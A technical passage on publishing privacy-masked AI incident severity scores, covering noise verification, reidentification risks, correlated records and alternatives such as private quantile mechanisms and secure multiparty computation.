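If no one knows how the noise grows with the true value, that relationship has to be estimated, which requires more data. *Bayesian Semiparametric Multivariate Density Deconvolution* (Sarkar, Pati and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for estimating it together with the true distribution. The method needs repeated measurements for at least some individuals, such as several days of diet records per person. If a lab discloses its rule, outsiders don't have to estimate the relationship, and the lab doesn't have to publish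 the same incident several times with fresh noise.

The lab can keep the total exact by subtracting the average of all 400 noise draws from each masked score. The adjusted noise values add up to zero and are still unrelated to the true scores, and each score typically moves by only about 0.7 points. The lab could instead match the total by multiplying all masked scores by a common factor, typically within a few percent of 1. This factor depends on the true scores, but an outsider can undo the scaling if the lab publishes the factor.

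Keeping totals exact is dangerous in small groups, such as one model's incidents in one quarter. In a group of two, subtracting the average noise leaves two equal and opposite noise values, which have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 14.1 and no longer follow the Laplace law. In a group of one, it removes the noise, so the published score is the true score.

Liu also considers a remainder method for shares that must add up to 1, in which the agency masks all but one and calculates the last by subtraction. With 400 scores, this would give the last record noise with a standard deviation of about 280 points. Exact totals, however the lab produces them, would also let someone who knew 399 of the scores work out the remaining one.

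### Checking that the lab drew the noise honestly

A lab could disclose a sound masking rule and not follow it. In the invented file, noise alone gives the recovered 90th percentile a standard error of 3.0 points. If the lab drew ten complete sets of noise and published the data masked with the set that gave the lowest estimate, it would lower the estimate by about 4.6 points on average. With 1,000 sets, the reduction would be nearly 10 points.

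A lab could also draw two noise values for each of its 40 worst incidents and keep the lower one, which would make these incidents look 7.5 points milder on average. The check on negative masked scores would not catch this, because incidents this severe almost never produce negative scores.

*Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) points out that a dishonest publisher can blame the noise for numbers it has falsified. Readers expect some error, and the publisher cannot reveal the noise to prove its innocence without also revealing the data. The solution is to settle the choices that matter before anyone knows the noise.

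#### Committed seeds

A computer can generate all 400 noise draws from a single random number, called a seed. Anyone with the seed and the code gets the same draws. The lab can use this to make its work checkable:

1. It finalizes the file of true scores and publishes a commitment to it. A commitment is a kind of digital sealed envelope, such as a cryptographic hash of the file together with a secret random number. It reveals nothing useful about the file, but the lab cannot change the file later without detection.
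2. It chooses a secret seed and publishes a commitment to that as well.
3. An outside party then announces a second random number.
4. The lab combines the two numbers into the final seed, generates the noise and publishes the masked file.
5. An auditor with confidential access to the file and the lab's seed reruns the code and checks that every masked score matches.

The third step is essential because a lab that chose the whole seed itself could try 1,000 seeds in private and commit to the one it liked best. Sun, Imola and He (2026), in *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation*, use the same order of steps to prevent such resampling when many users each send one noisy answer to a server. Each user commits to an answer and a share of the randomness, receives the server's share, and then sends the noisy answer with a proof that it is correct. For the methods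 they implemented, this took less than half a second per user on average.

Their protocol still allows a user to see the noisy answer and decide not to send it. For three methods they studied, this "selective dropout" does much less damage than sending arbitrary answers, and the advantage grows with the square root of the number of categories. For a fourth, the two attacks do about equal damage. A lab could do something similar by abandoning a release that looked bad and starting again. The lab should therefore announce the publication date and the number of records before it receives the second random number, so that outsiders would notice a missing file or missing rows.

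*Vεrity*, by Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, offers a stronger remedy by hiding the noisy answer from the user until after it has been sent. But according to Sun and colleagues, the user and the server each need more than 20 minutes of computing for even a single yes-or-no answer.

#### Proofs without an auditor

A zero-knowledge proof can replace the auditor by letting the lab convince anyone that it ran the disclosed code on the committed file and seed, without revealing either. Biswas and Cormode built such a proof for counts. The publisher commits to a long series of private coin flips, and a public coin flip then determines whether each one is reversed. Neither side can control the result, and only the publisher knows it. The noise is the number of heads. For ε = 1 and an allowed failure probability of 1 in 10 billion, their formula requires about 2,400 flips, but the number grows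 with 1/ε².

Sun and He (2025), in *VDDP*, replaced the coin flips with discrete Laplace noise, which suits whole-number severity scores. Producing a proof was between 50 and about 4 million times faster than with the coin flips, with the largest gains for small ε. They also describe a discovery from 2026 that an attacker can hide a backdoor in privacy software, increasing the privacy loss without limit while the output looks normal to every outside party. No statistical check on a masked file would reveal such a backdoor, so someone has to verify the computation itself.

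*Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (Kwon, 2025) presents a way to compute a median privately and prove that the computation was done correctly. The method picks a value at random, strongly favoring values near the middle of the file. With up to 7,000 records, producing the proof took minutes and checking it took less than a second. Changing the target rank should extend the method to other quantiles.

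However, Kwon assumes that many separate, honest people supply the records and the random numbers. The choice is properly random if at least one of them draws a number fairly. An AI lab would supply all of its own records, so at least one random number would have to come from outside the lab.

Some proofs of this kind would not help outsiders recover quantiles. *PAC to the Future (2026)* also generates noise from a seed and proves that the calculation is correct, but it keeps the noise parameters secret. Readers could be sure that the publisher had followed its rule but still couldn't undo the noise.

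For a file of 400 incidents, having an auditor rerun the code is simpler than any of these proofs. A proof is more useful if the lab will not let outsiders see the file, or if readers do not trust the auditor.

#### False and missing records

None of these methods shows that the original file is true. A commitment proves that the lab did not change the file afterwards, but the lab could have lowered scores or left out incidents beforehand. Kwon explicitly excludes dishonest data providers from the analysis. One version of Vεrity can check inputs against a third party that holds the correct values, but for most AI incidents no such party exists.

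Leaving out records can distort the results more than choosing favorable noise. If the lab omitted its 20 worst incidents, the 90th percentile would fall from 46 to about 39, a larger change than the lab could expect from picking the most favorable of ten sets of noise.

Committing to each incident when it is first logged would make later omissions harder, because every missing entry would need an explanation. It would not reveal incidents the lab never logged. To find those, an auditor needs a separate source, such as customer complaints or security alerts. If 5% of the incidents in that source were missing from the lab's file, a check of 60 chosen at random would find at least one missing incident about 95% of the time.

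## What the masked file reveals about a single incident

Even if the lab draws the noise honestly, each row of the masked file carries information about one incident. An outsider who has recovered the distribution of true scores can combine it with the noise law to estimate the true score behind any masked one. The tool is Bayes' rule, which gives the density of the true score at x, once the masked score z is known, as

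g(x) · f(z − x) / h(z),

where g, f and h are the densities of the true scores, the noise and the masked scores. A true score is plausible if it is common in the file and the noise could easily have moved it to z. The maximum likelihood method already uses this rule to divide each masked score among the candidates.

### A masked score of 98

In the invented file (exponential true scores with mean 20, Laplace noise with b = 10), about four of the 400 masked scores are 98 or higher. For an incident with a masked score of exactly 98, the rule gives:

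| Claim about the true score | Before seeing the masked score | After |
|---|---|---|
| Above 38 | 15% | 97% |
| In the worst tenth (above 46) | 10% | 95% |
| Above 98 | 0.7% | 25% |
| Within 10 points of 98 | 0.8% | 49% |

The true score has a 90% chance of lying between 46 and 109, so the reader can't know the exact score but can be almost sure that the incident was severe.

Liu, Giannella and Kargupta's *A Survey of Attack Techniques on Privacy-Preserving Data Perturbation Methods* describes an attack that picks the most probable true value, which here is 98 itself. The median of the possible true scores is lower, at 90, because milder incidents are more common and some of them receive large positive noise.

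An outsider can reach this conclusion without recovering the distribution of true scores precisely. Someone who estimated the mean true score at 15 instead of 20 would still find a 92% chance that this incident scored above 38.

Gaps in the recovered distribution can further narrow the range of possible true values. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the noise is uniform between −1 and 1 and a masked value is 1, so the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 2. If the recovered distribution has values only from 0 to 1 and from 5 to 6, the true value must lie between 0 and 1. Similarly, if a lab's incidents were all either trivial glitches or serious failures, a reader could often tell which kind a masked score came from.

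### Extreme scores

Noise hides a record among others that could have produced the same masked score. Only about three of the 400 incidents truly score above 98, so the worst ones have little company. The direct remedy is more noise, which makes the recovered quantiles less accurate:

| b | Chance that an incident masked as 98 is in the worst tenth | Error of the recovered 90th percentile, 400 records |
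|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 4.1 points |
| 22 | 52% | 7.2 points |
| 50 | 23% | 14 points |

With b = 50, that chance never exceeds 25%, however high the masked score, because the noise has a heavier tail than the true scores. A very high masked score therefore usually comes from a very large noise draw.

Capping the true scores at 60 before adding noise with b = 10 would lower the chance from 95% to 77%, but it would remove all detail above 60.

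Klein, Mathew and Sinha (2014), in *Noise Multiplication for Statistical Disclosure Control of Extreme Values*, proposed masking only the largest incomes. The agency publishes values up to a threshold C unchanged, multiplies each value above C by random noise, and discloses both C and the noise law. In one of two versions, it also marks the altered values. Klein and colleagues assumed log-normal incomes and compared the method with top coding and synthetic data, using simulations and data from the 2000 US Current Population Survey. They argue that noise multiplication keeps more information about the top of the distribution than top coding does, and lets the agency adjust the strength of the protection through the noise law.

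The method suits a lab less well because it would publish the exact scores of all ordinary incidents and would not hide which incidents were severe. Unaltered values never exceed C, so any published value above C must belong to an incident that truly scored above C, even in the version without marks.

### Known limits of the scale

Masking hides less when a value is near a known limit. Ghatak and colleagues give a simple example in which true values lie between 0 and 1. If a masked value is 1.05, then 1 is a better guess of the true value than 1.05.

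In the invented file, a reader who sees any negative masked score, whether −1 or −30, can infer that the true score averages 6.7 and has a 90% chance of being below 15. Clipping these scores to 0 therefore adds no protection. Increasing the noise to b = 22 does help, because it raises the 90% bound from 15 to 24.

If a lab decides that mild ratings need no protection, a customer that suffered a serious loss could discover that the lab had probably rated the incident as trivial.

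An upper limit has a similar effect. Suppose the lab caps true scores at 100 and keeps b = 10. Only 0.7% of incidents sit at the cap, but any masked score above 100 has a 50% chance of belonging to one of them. The cap hides how far above 100 the incident would have scored, but not that it was among the worst. A lower cap puts more incidents at the limit, which makes each one harder to identify but loses more of the upper tail.

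### Linking to publicly reported incidents

A reader who knows of an incident from the press may try to find its row. Suppose its true score is 98. The incident would have the highest masked score in the whole file only about 6% of the time, since about three others have higher true scores. If the lab also publishes the quarter and the model, and only 20 records share the incident's labels, it would have the highest masked score in that group about 80% of the time.

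The reader could then learn anything else published in the same row and how the lab rated a public event, which might interest a plaintiff's lawyer. The reader could also learn from the absence of a high score. An incident with a true score of 110 has only a 0.3% chance of a masked score below 60, so if no masked score in the file exceeds 60, the lab almost certainly rated the incident much lower or left it out. Such inferences help public accountability, but a lab should expect readers to make them.

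The lab could merge quarters or models, but outsiders could then no longer compare them. It could also publish only a random half of the records, so that nobody can be sure a given incident is in the file. In the invented file, publishing half would raise the error of the 90th percentile from 4.1 to roughly 5.5 points.

Breutigam and Reischuk (2025), in *Statistical Privacy*, found that publishing results from a random sample compares favorably with adding noise. They assume a reader who knows the distribution of the data but not the individual entries, much like the outsider here. However, they studied counts, where uncertainty about the other records helps to hide each one, and a file with one row per incident lacks that benefit. If a severe incident is in the sample, its masked score reveals as much as it would in the full file.

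### Several masked columns

Labs may want to publish other quantities besides severity, such as financial loss and the number of people affected. If these quantities rise and fall together, each masked column gives the reader more information about the same incident.

In 2003, Kargupta, Datta and colleagues, in *On the Privacy Preserving Properties of Random Data Perturbation Techniques*, showed how to exploit such patterns. Independent noise spreads its variance almost evenly over all directions in a table of many columns, while correlated data concentrate theirs in a few. The attack has three steps:

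1. Compute the covariance matrix of the masked columns and its eigenvalues, which measure the variance in each direction.
2. Use the disclosed noise variance to work out the range of eigenvalues that noise alone would produce.
3. Discard the directions within that range and project the masked data onto the rest.

Kargupta and colleagues tried this on 300 artificial records with 35 columns, each following a regular pattern such as a sine wave, and on an audio recording. The filter recovered individual values closely until the noise had a larger variance than the data, at which point it became too inaccurate. It also did poorly on a real dataset with a large random component of its own.

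The filter has no pattern to extract from a single column of unrelated scores in random order, even though the true scores in the invented file have twice the variance of the noise, which is within the range where the filter worked. A lab that listed incidents by date could create a pattern, because a fault may cause a run of similar scores. Shuffling the rows prevents this, and outsiders lose only the exact order.

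Huang, Du and Chen (2005), in *Deriving private information from randomized data*, identified correlation between columns as the key factor in reconstruction. The two methods they tested, one based on principal components and one on Bayes' rule, both became more accurate as the correlation rose. According to Liu and colleagues, this is because when k directions out of n hold nearly all the variation in the data, projecting onto them leaves only k/n of the noise variance. If four columns on the same scale all reflected one underlying severity, the projection would reduce the standard deviation of the noise from 14.1 to 7.1.

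Huang and colleagues made both attacks less accurate by giving the noise a correlation structure similar to that of the data. This change barely affects outsiders who want quantiles of one column at a time, because the noise in each column can still follow the disclosed Laplace law. They need the joint law of the noise only to study columns together.

Some danger remains even with correlated noise. Domingo-Ferrer, Sebé and Castellà-Roca (2004), in *On the Security of Noise Addition for Privacy in Statistical Databases*, extended the recovery of distributions to several columns at once. According to Liu and colleagues, the 2004 paper found that the recovered joint distribution can itself expose individuals, and that the risk grows with the number of columns. For example, an incident with an ordinary severity and an ordinary loss may be the only one with that combination.

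In the more recent *Exploiting attribute correlation for reconstruction attacks on differentially private multi-attributed data*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a machine-learning attack on 44,593 vehicle trips and 4,788 company financial records. They gave a simulated attacker half of each dataset without noise and masked every attribute in the other half separately. The attacker trained a model to predict a sensitive attribute, such as a trip's end point, from the others. Against Laplace noise, the best model reduced the average distance to the true values by 46.84% for the trips and 50.50% for the companies.

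These conditions favored the attacker. Few outsiders would have hundreds of unmasked incident records in a lab's own format, though a former employee or a rival with a similar file might. The sensitive financial attribute was also the exact sum of the others. A severity score could be similarly exposed if the lab calculates it by a formula from columns it also publishes. If the other columns determine severity and the lab masks them independently, Jiang and colleagues' bound on the effective budget for severity is the larger of severity's own ε and the sum of the other columns' ε values. If severity and four such columns each have ε = 2, the effective budget for severity is up to 8.

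Before release, a lab can check how much its columns reveal about one another. *The Hidden Cost of Correlation* (2025) measured how much one masked attribute revealed about another, then tested whether the result could be due to chance by comparing it with results from 10,000 copies of the data in which the columns had been shuffled independently.

### Averaging the noise away

Related incidents allow a simpler attack. If one fault caused 20 incidents with equal true scores and a reader can tell which rows belong to it, averaging their masked scores cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 14.1 to 3.2. With Laplace noise, the median of the 20 masked scores would usually be closer to the true score than the average is. If the true scores differ, the reader learns their average with the same precision.

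One remedy is to withhold cluster labels, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge the uncertainty in the process quantiles. A lab that needs to publish the labels could use the same noise draw for every incident in a cluster, so that averaging the incidents would not reduce the noise. But readers would then see the exact differences between those incidents. The error that masking adds to the file's quantiles could also be up to 4.5 times as large, because the file would contain 20 separate noise draws instead of 400.

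Repeated releases work the same way. If a lab publishes the same incident four times with fresh noise, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 7.1. Even without row numbers, a reader can often match the worst incidents across releases by their high scores. If the incident masked as 98 appeared as 98 again in a second release, the chance that its true score lies within 10 points of 98 would rise from 49% to 83%.

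Republishing the old masked scores avoids this, but readers can then see the size of any correction the lab makes. If the lab raises a true score from 30 to 60 and keeps the original noise, the published value also rises by exactly 30. Fresh noise hides the correction better but uses more of the privacy budget. For a small correction, the lab could leave the published score alone and accept a slight error in the quantiles.

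### What differential privacy promises for related records

If the records are independent, the published value for a record with ε = 1 can multiply the odds of any claim about its true score by at most 2.7. A 10% chance that the incident is in the worst tenth could therefore rise to at most 23%.

The budgets for a group of records add up. Changing one record multiplies the probability of any given output by at most e^ε, so changing 20 multiplies it by at most e^(20ε). If the budget is 0.1 for one record, it is 2 for a cluster of 20, and the maximum factor rises from 1.1 to 7.4.

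The formal guarantee for single records can therefore be misleading. In *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund (2025) retell an example by Kifer and Machanavajjhala. Bob's medical attribute is a number j, and a database that includes him has j × 10,000 cancer patients. A count of the patients with Laplace noise of scale 10 satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.1. But anyone can divide the published count by 10,000, round the result, and almost certainly find Bob's number. At a lab, if one known type of fault typically causes about 50 incidents and another about 200, a noisy count can similarly reveal which one occurred.

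Saeidian and colleagues proved a general version. They measure leakage by comparing the chance of guessing a secret before and after seeing the output. For the incident masked as 98, the chance that it is in the worst tenth rose by a factor of 9.5, and the largest possible factor was 10. If records are independent, ε also bounds the logarithm of this factor for each record.

To show what can happen otherwise, they built a file of yes-or-no records in which, with some probability, all the others copy the first. They published the share of "yes" answers with enough Laplace noise to satisfy differential privacy. As the file grows, some outputs reveal almost as much about the first record as publishing it would. This holds even if such copying becomes rarer in larger files. However, the result concerns the worst possible output, and such outputs are rare when copying is rare.

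#### Whether this is a failure of differential privacy

Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) argue in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* that critics expect the wrong guarantee from differential privacy. It limits the effect a data point has on the output, but doesn't guarantee any limit on what people can infer from correlations. In their example, Ada and her son Byron both join a health survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect both her answer and Byron's, so changing her health status could have up to twice the effect on the output that ε allows for one record. But if only her answer changes, ε limits the effect, however closely she and Byron are related.

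This reading of the definition is sound, and it explains why the definition doesn't assume independence. The lab still has to decide what it wants to protect. If a competitor wants to know how serious a certain fault was, and that fault produced 20 incident records, limiting the effect of each record offers little protection.

#### Definitions that allow for dependence

In *Correlated Data in Differential Privacy*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) sort the responses to correlated data into three groups. Some describe the correlation with parameters, some model it, and some use a framework called Pufferfish, in which the data holder states which secrets to protect and what an attacker might believe about the data, including how records are related.

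Dependent differential privacy belongs to the first group. *Improving Utility for Privacy-Preserving Analysis of Correlated Columns using Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) explains that this method replaces the usual sensitivity, the largest change one record can cause, with a "dependent sensitivity" that grows with the links between records. If each incident in a cluster of 20 had a dependence coefficient of 0.3 with every other, the sensitivity would be 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times as large. A lab with scores capped at 100 would then need b = 67 instead of 10 to keep ε at 10.

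The coefficients are hard to know. A lab that sets them too low overstates its protection, and one that sets them too high adds more noise than it needs. *Correlated-Sequence Differential Privacy* (2025) adds that the noise these methods require for streaming data grows roughly in proportion to the length of the stream, which makes them impractical for frequent releases.

### Whose privacy the noise protects

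Reuben (2022) distinguishes respondent privacy, which protects the people whom the records describe, from owner privacy, which protects the organizations that contribute data to a joint calculation. An incident file involves at least three parties: a person harmed in one incident, a customer with several incidents, and the lab. With scores capped at 100, their budgets differ greatly:

| Protected party | Records | ε with b = 10 | b needed for ε = 10 |
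|---|---|---|---|
| Person in one incident | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Customer with 20 incidents | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Lab | 400 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The main danger to a person is usually linkage, since the severity score matters only to someone who can connect it to a name. Removing identifying columns and using broad labels may help more than adding noise. The lab should also count each person's incidents, because someone who was harmed repeatedly has a larger privacy budget than the one in the first row.

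A customer needs protection for all of its incidents together. A lab could limit how many incidents from one customer enter the file, choosing them at random. With a limit of five, b = 50 would be enough for ε = 10. The quantiles would then give less weight to the largest customers, so the lab would have to disclose the limit.

The lab cannot protect itself this way. The last row of the table corresponds to free-lunch privacy, which requires the output to look nearly the same for any two possible files. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) shows that this limits the leakage about every record, however the records are related. But with b = 4,000, even the average of all 400 masked scores would have a standard error of 283 points on a 100-point scale. The lab's own secret is how severe its incidents generally are, and noise strong enough to hide that would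 also make the quantiles useless.

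## Other ways to publish the same quantiles

A lab that masks every record adds hundreds of separate random errors to its file. It could instead calculate the quantiles itself and add noise only to the results, pool its data with other labs, let a trusted outsider read the file, or publish a simple table. Most of these options give more accurate quantiles than masked records do for the same privacy budget, but they require more trust or let readers answer fewer questions.

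### Noise on a count

Suppose 12 of a lab's 400 incidents are at the top severity level. At ε = 1, Laplace noise gives that count a standard error of only 1.4 incidents.

With the four-level randomized response described earlier, the standard error for the same file is about 10 incidents, even though the budget is nearly twice as large (ε = 1.95). At ε = 1, the standard error would be about 26, more than twice the count.

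To publish the counts at all four levels, a lab needs b = 2/ε, because changing one record can lower one count and raise another. Each count then has a standard error of 2.8 incidents at ε = 1, which is still far smaller than under randomized response.

### The exponential mechanism for one quantile

Quantiles are harder to protect than counts. In the worst case, changing one record can move a quantile across the whole scale, so plain Laplace noise would need b = 100 on a 100-point scale at ε = 1. The exponential mechanism avoids this by judging each possible answer by its rank in the file instead of its distance in points. Gillenwater, Joseph and Kulesza (2021), in *Differentially Private Quantiles*, describe the standard version:

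1. Choose a range for the scores, such as 0 to 100, without looking at the file. Move any score outside the range to the nearest limit.
2. Sort the n scores and add the two limits, which leaves n + 1 gaps between neighboring values.
3. Give the gap with j scores below it the weight e^(−ε|j − r|/2) × (width of the gap), where r is the wanted rank. For the 90th percentile of 400 records, r is 360.
4. Pick a gap at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
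5. Publish a random number drawn uniformly from that gap.

Changing one record changes the rank of any possible answer by at most 1, so it changes the exponential factor by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The sum of the weights can also change by at most this factor, so the combined change is at most a factor of e^ε.

The ten incidents from the first section (2, 3, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 20, 35 and 90) show how the weights work and why ten records are far too few for this method. The median lies between 8 and 9, but that gap is only one point wide, so at ε = 1 the mechanism picks it 5% of the time. It picks the gap from 35 to 90, which is 55 points wide, about 37% of the time.

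With 400 records it works well. Near the 90th percentile of the invented file, the gaps average half a point, and the weights fall by 39% with each rank. The table compares the resulting error in the file quantile with the error from masked scores:

| Method | ε | Standard error in ranks | Typical error in severity points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential mechanism | 1 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Masked scores, b = 10 | 10 | 6 | 3.2 |
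| Masked scores, b = 100 | 1 | 40 | 26 |

At the same budget, deconvolution's error is about 15 times as large. Its figures for b = 100 are rough, but an error near 26 points on a 100-point scale makes the estimate useless.

For the process quantile, the exponential mechanism raises the error only from 3.0 points to about 3.4. Ramsay and Diaz-Rodriguez (2025) proved in *Differentially Private Boxplots* that, for quantiles away from the extremes, the error from privacy shrinks roughly like 1/n, while sampling error shrinks like 1/√n. In a file of several thousand incidents, privacy at ε = 1 would therefore add almost no error.

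The mechanism never picks the gap between two tied scores, because that gap has no width. If 60% of a lab's incidents score exactly 0, the mechanism therefore cannot return the true median of 0. Gillenwater and colleagues found that first adding a small amount of random noise to the scores, chosen independently of the data, solves this problem in practice.

*Near-Optimal Private Tests for Simple and MLR Hypotheses* (2026) bounds the error of another method, which searches for the quantile in T steps. The method uses Gaussian differential privacy, a different definition of privacy with its own budget μ. With probability 1 − β, the rank error is below 1 + √(2T·ln(T/β))/μ. For 20 steps, μ = 1 and β = 0.05, the bound is about 17 ranks, and the usual error should be smaller.

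#### Smooth sensitivity

A lab could also add noise directly to the quantile, using less noise when changing one record would move the quantile only a little. Changing one record can move the median by at most 1 point in a file with scores of 49, 50 and 51, but by as much as 50 points in a file with scores of 0, 50 and 100. The largest change possible for a particular file is called its local sensitivity.

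The lab cannot simply scale the noise to the local sensitivity, because the amount of noise would then reveal something about the file. Smooth sensitivity solves this by also considering files that differ from the real one in k records. It takes the largest value of

e^(−βk) × (highest local sensitivity among files that differ in k records)

over all k, where β controls how quickly more distant files stop mattering. Changing one record can then change the noise scale only by a factor of e^β. For the 90th percentile of the invented file, the local sensitivity is typically below 1 point, and the smooth sensitivity with β = 0.1 is about 2.4 points. The lab still has to multiply this by a factor that depends on ε.

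In tests with 1,000 records and ε = 1, Gillenwater and colleagues found that the exponential mechanism estimated the median with roughly a tenth of the error of smooth sensitivity, although their setup favored smooth sensitivity.

### Several quantiles at once

If a lab uses the exponential mechanism separately for the median, 75th and 90th percentiles, it has to divide its privacy budget among them. If the total budget is ε = 1 and each quantile gets a third, the standard error of each rises from about 3 ranks to between 8 and 9.

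Gillenwater and colleagues' method, JointExp, chooses all the quantiles together. It compares the number of records between each pair of neighboring answers with the number that should be there, and is more likely to choose sets of answers for which the differences are small. Changing one record affects at most two of these counts, however many quantiles the lab wants, so the lab does not have to split the privacy budget among them. For three quantiles at ε = 1, each standard error is between 4 and 5 ranks.

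In tests on simulated scores and data on books, JointExp typically had a half to a third of the error of the next best method, but this advantage disappeared at around 30 quantiles. *Private Statistical Estimation of Many Quantiles* (2023) describes a later, recursive method with strong accuracy guarantees. It finds a middle quantile, splits the data there and does the same to each part. This suits long lists of quantiles, but a lab publishing three or four has little reason to prefer it.

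To answer many different questions, the lab could publish a private histogram. *Pure Differentially Private Query Release via Laplace Input Smoothing* (2026) presents a method that keeps the largest error small across a list of questions fixed in advance. The number of records it needs grows with log(2d/β)·log(2k)/(εα²), where d is the number of possible scores, k the number of questions, α the largest allowed error in a share, and β the chance of exceeding it. For 100 scores, 100 questions, an error of 5 percentage points, β = 0.05 and ε = 1, this comes to about 17,600 records, before multiplying by a constant. The method therefore suits large evaluation datasets, but 400 incidents are too few for it.

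### The worst few incidents

The exponential mechanism works poorly at the very top of the file. Suppose a lab sets the range at 0 to 200 and wants the 99th percentile of the invented file, which is close to the fourth-highest score. The highest true score averages about 131, leaving an empty gap of nearly 70 points below the limit of 200. At ε = 1, the mechanism picks this gap roughly 30% of the time and returns a random number from it. With a range of 0 to 1,000, it does so more than 80% of the time.

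Ramsay and Diaz-Rodriguez proved that adding records does not generally solve this problem. For the lowest or highest few records, the exponential mechanism, JointExp and the recursive method almost always fail to converge to the right value unless the lab's chosen range matches the true limits of the distribution. The finding does not apply to the 90th percentile, which has 40 incidents above it in a file of 400 and more in a larger file.

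They recommend an algorithm called "unbounded" for the extremes. It tries rising thresholds and stops at the first one where the share of records below it, with noise added, reaches a target that also has noise added. Its estimates converge even for the maximum, but it is less accurate than the other methods in the middle of the distribution. Their private boxplot therefore allocates half the privacy budget to JointExp for the median and quartiles, three eighths to the unbounded algorithm for the minimum and maximum, and the rest to noisy counts of outliers.

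A test of the private boxplot used 40,738 Airbnb listings in New York and a total budget of ε = 1. The private plots showed most of the patterns in the real prices, but they wrongly showed higher and more variable prices for shared rooms in Staten Island, which had only nine such listings. A lab that divided 400 incidents by model and quarter would have the same problem.

For severe incidents, the best choice is often a noisy count of those that score above a fixed threshold. In the invented file, for example, about 33 incidents score above 50.

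### Confidence intervals

Outsiders who see only a private quantile cannot tell how far apart the scores near it are, so they cannot convert its rank error into points. To let them judge the error in points, the lab has to publish an interval as well, which uses some of the privacy budget.

A lab could use two other quantiles as the ends of the confidence interval. In *Differentially Private Nonparametric Confidence Intervals Under Minimal Distributional Assumptions*, Shoham, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) credit Drechsler and colleagues with doing this for the median. For the 90th percentile of the invented process, a lab could publish private estimates of the scores at ranks 344 and 376, with ε = 0.5 for each. The 95% interval would run from about 39 to 56 on average, compared with 41 to 53 without privacy.

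Shoham and colleagues' method works with almost any private estimator. It draws many random subsets of the file, applies the estimator to each, and builds an interval from the spread of the results. In tests on medians and two other statistics, its 90% intervals contained the true value as often as stated and were often narrower than those of other general methods. Some of those other methods produced intervals that missed the true value too often. However, the median tests used ε = 5, a much weaker privacy guarantee than ε = 1.

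Repeated sampling uses up the privacy budget because each subset reveals a little more. Pandey, Loh and colleagues (2026), in *One-Shot Private Confidence Regions via Resampling*, add noise only once, to the final width of the interval. The privacy penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, rather than the square root as in earlier methods, and doesn't grow at all if no record appears twice in a sample. For quantiles, they scale the noise to the smooth sensitivity, so the interval can be very wide where scores are sparse, as they are near the 99th percentile. They also assume i.i.d. records, so a lab whose incidents come from a few faults would get intervals that are too narrow.

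If the lab assumes a model, it can instead publish an interval for the model's parameters. In *PRECISE*, Zhou and Liu (2025) draw plausible parameter values given the data, add noise to a histogram of these values, and read the ends of the interval from it. In their experiments, the intervals had the right coverage and were much narrower than those from existing methods. For exponential scores, multiplying the ends of an interval for the mean by 2.3 gives an interval for the 90th percentile. That interval can be wrong if the scores are not exponential, even when the method works well.

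### Pooling records without a trusted collector

Several labs could pool their incidents, which would make the file larger and make it harder to tell which lab had which incident. The labs compete, so they may not want any single organization to hold all the scores.

#### Local protocols

In a local protocol, the holder of each record adds the randomness before sending anything. A coordinator might ask whether a record's score is at or below 46, and the holder would reverse the true answer with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), or 27% at ε = 1. If the holders answered this one question for all 400 records in the invented file, the recovered share would have a standard error of 4.8 percentage points, or 19 ranks. This error is half that of deconvolution at ε = 1 but six times that of the exponential mechanism.

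The coordinator does not know the right threshold in advance and has to search for it. Aamand, Boninsegna and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Protocols for Distributed Private Quantile Estimation*, developed a protocol that asks one record at a time and uses the answers so far to choose the next threshold. The number of records it needs grows like

log B / (ε²α²),

where B is the number of possible scores and α the allowed error in the share. They proved that for small ε, no local protocol can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A protocol that sends out all its questions at once is easier to run but needs more records, by roughly another factor of log B.

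Reducing the error from 5 percentage points to 1 therefore takes 25 times as many records. A single lab gains little from such a protocol because it already knows its own scores. The protocol makes more sense when thousands of customers each hold a record they do not want to send to the lab.

#### Secure computation

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another. In *Piquantε* (Keller, Imola and colleagues, 2025), the holder of each score splits it into two random-looking numbers. A score of 46 could become 713 and 333, which add up to 1,046, or 46 modulo 1,000. The holder sends each number to a different server, and neither number reveals anything about the score unless the two servers collude.

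The servers then run a version of the exponential mechanism on the hidden scores. Sorting hidden values is slow, so the system uses part of the privacy budget to release noisy intermediate statistics that reduce the work. It estimated five quantiles from a million records in under a minute, with errors up to 10,000 times smaller than those of local methods. This accuracy advantage grows roughly with the square root of the number of records, so it would be much smaller for a few thousand incidents.

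For AI labs, an industry body could run one server and an independent nonprofit the other. Keller and colleagues mention Divvi Up, a service of the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group, as existing infrastructure for this. The system protects the scores even if one server breaks the rules, but it cannot verify that a lab submitted its real incidents.

#### SCRAM

Companies have already used secure computation for incident data. MIT researchers built SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement) so that firms could pool information about cyberattacks and the resulting losses. Each firm encrypts a spreadsheet, the platform adds up the matching cells, and the firms use their own keys to decrypt only the totals.

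According to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, the first run combined 50 security incidents from seven companies, which averaged 50,000 employees. (A later paper by the researchers gives the number of companies as six.) Failures involving malware defenses, communication over unauthorized ports, and security log management had each caused more than $1 million in total losses. Every company had said it blocked unauthorized ports, so the pooled data showed a weakness their own assessments had missed.

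*Mind the Gap*, that later paper by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, used data on incidents between January 2021 and June 2023 from 25 firms with combined revenues of $23 billion. Among other totals, the platform counted incidents in five bands of financial loss, from $1,000–5,000 up to more than $5 million. A reader can tell from these counts which band contains the median or the 90th percentile. *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking* (Baral, Reynolds and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 83 municipalities.

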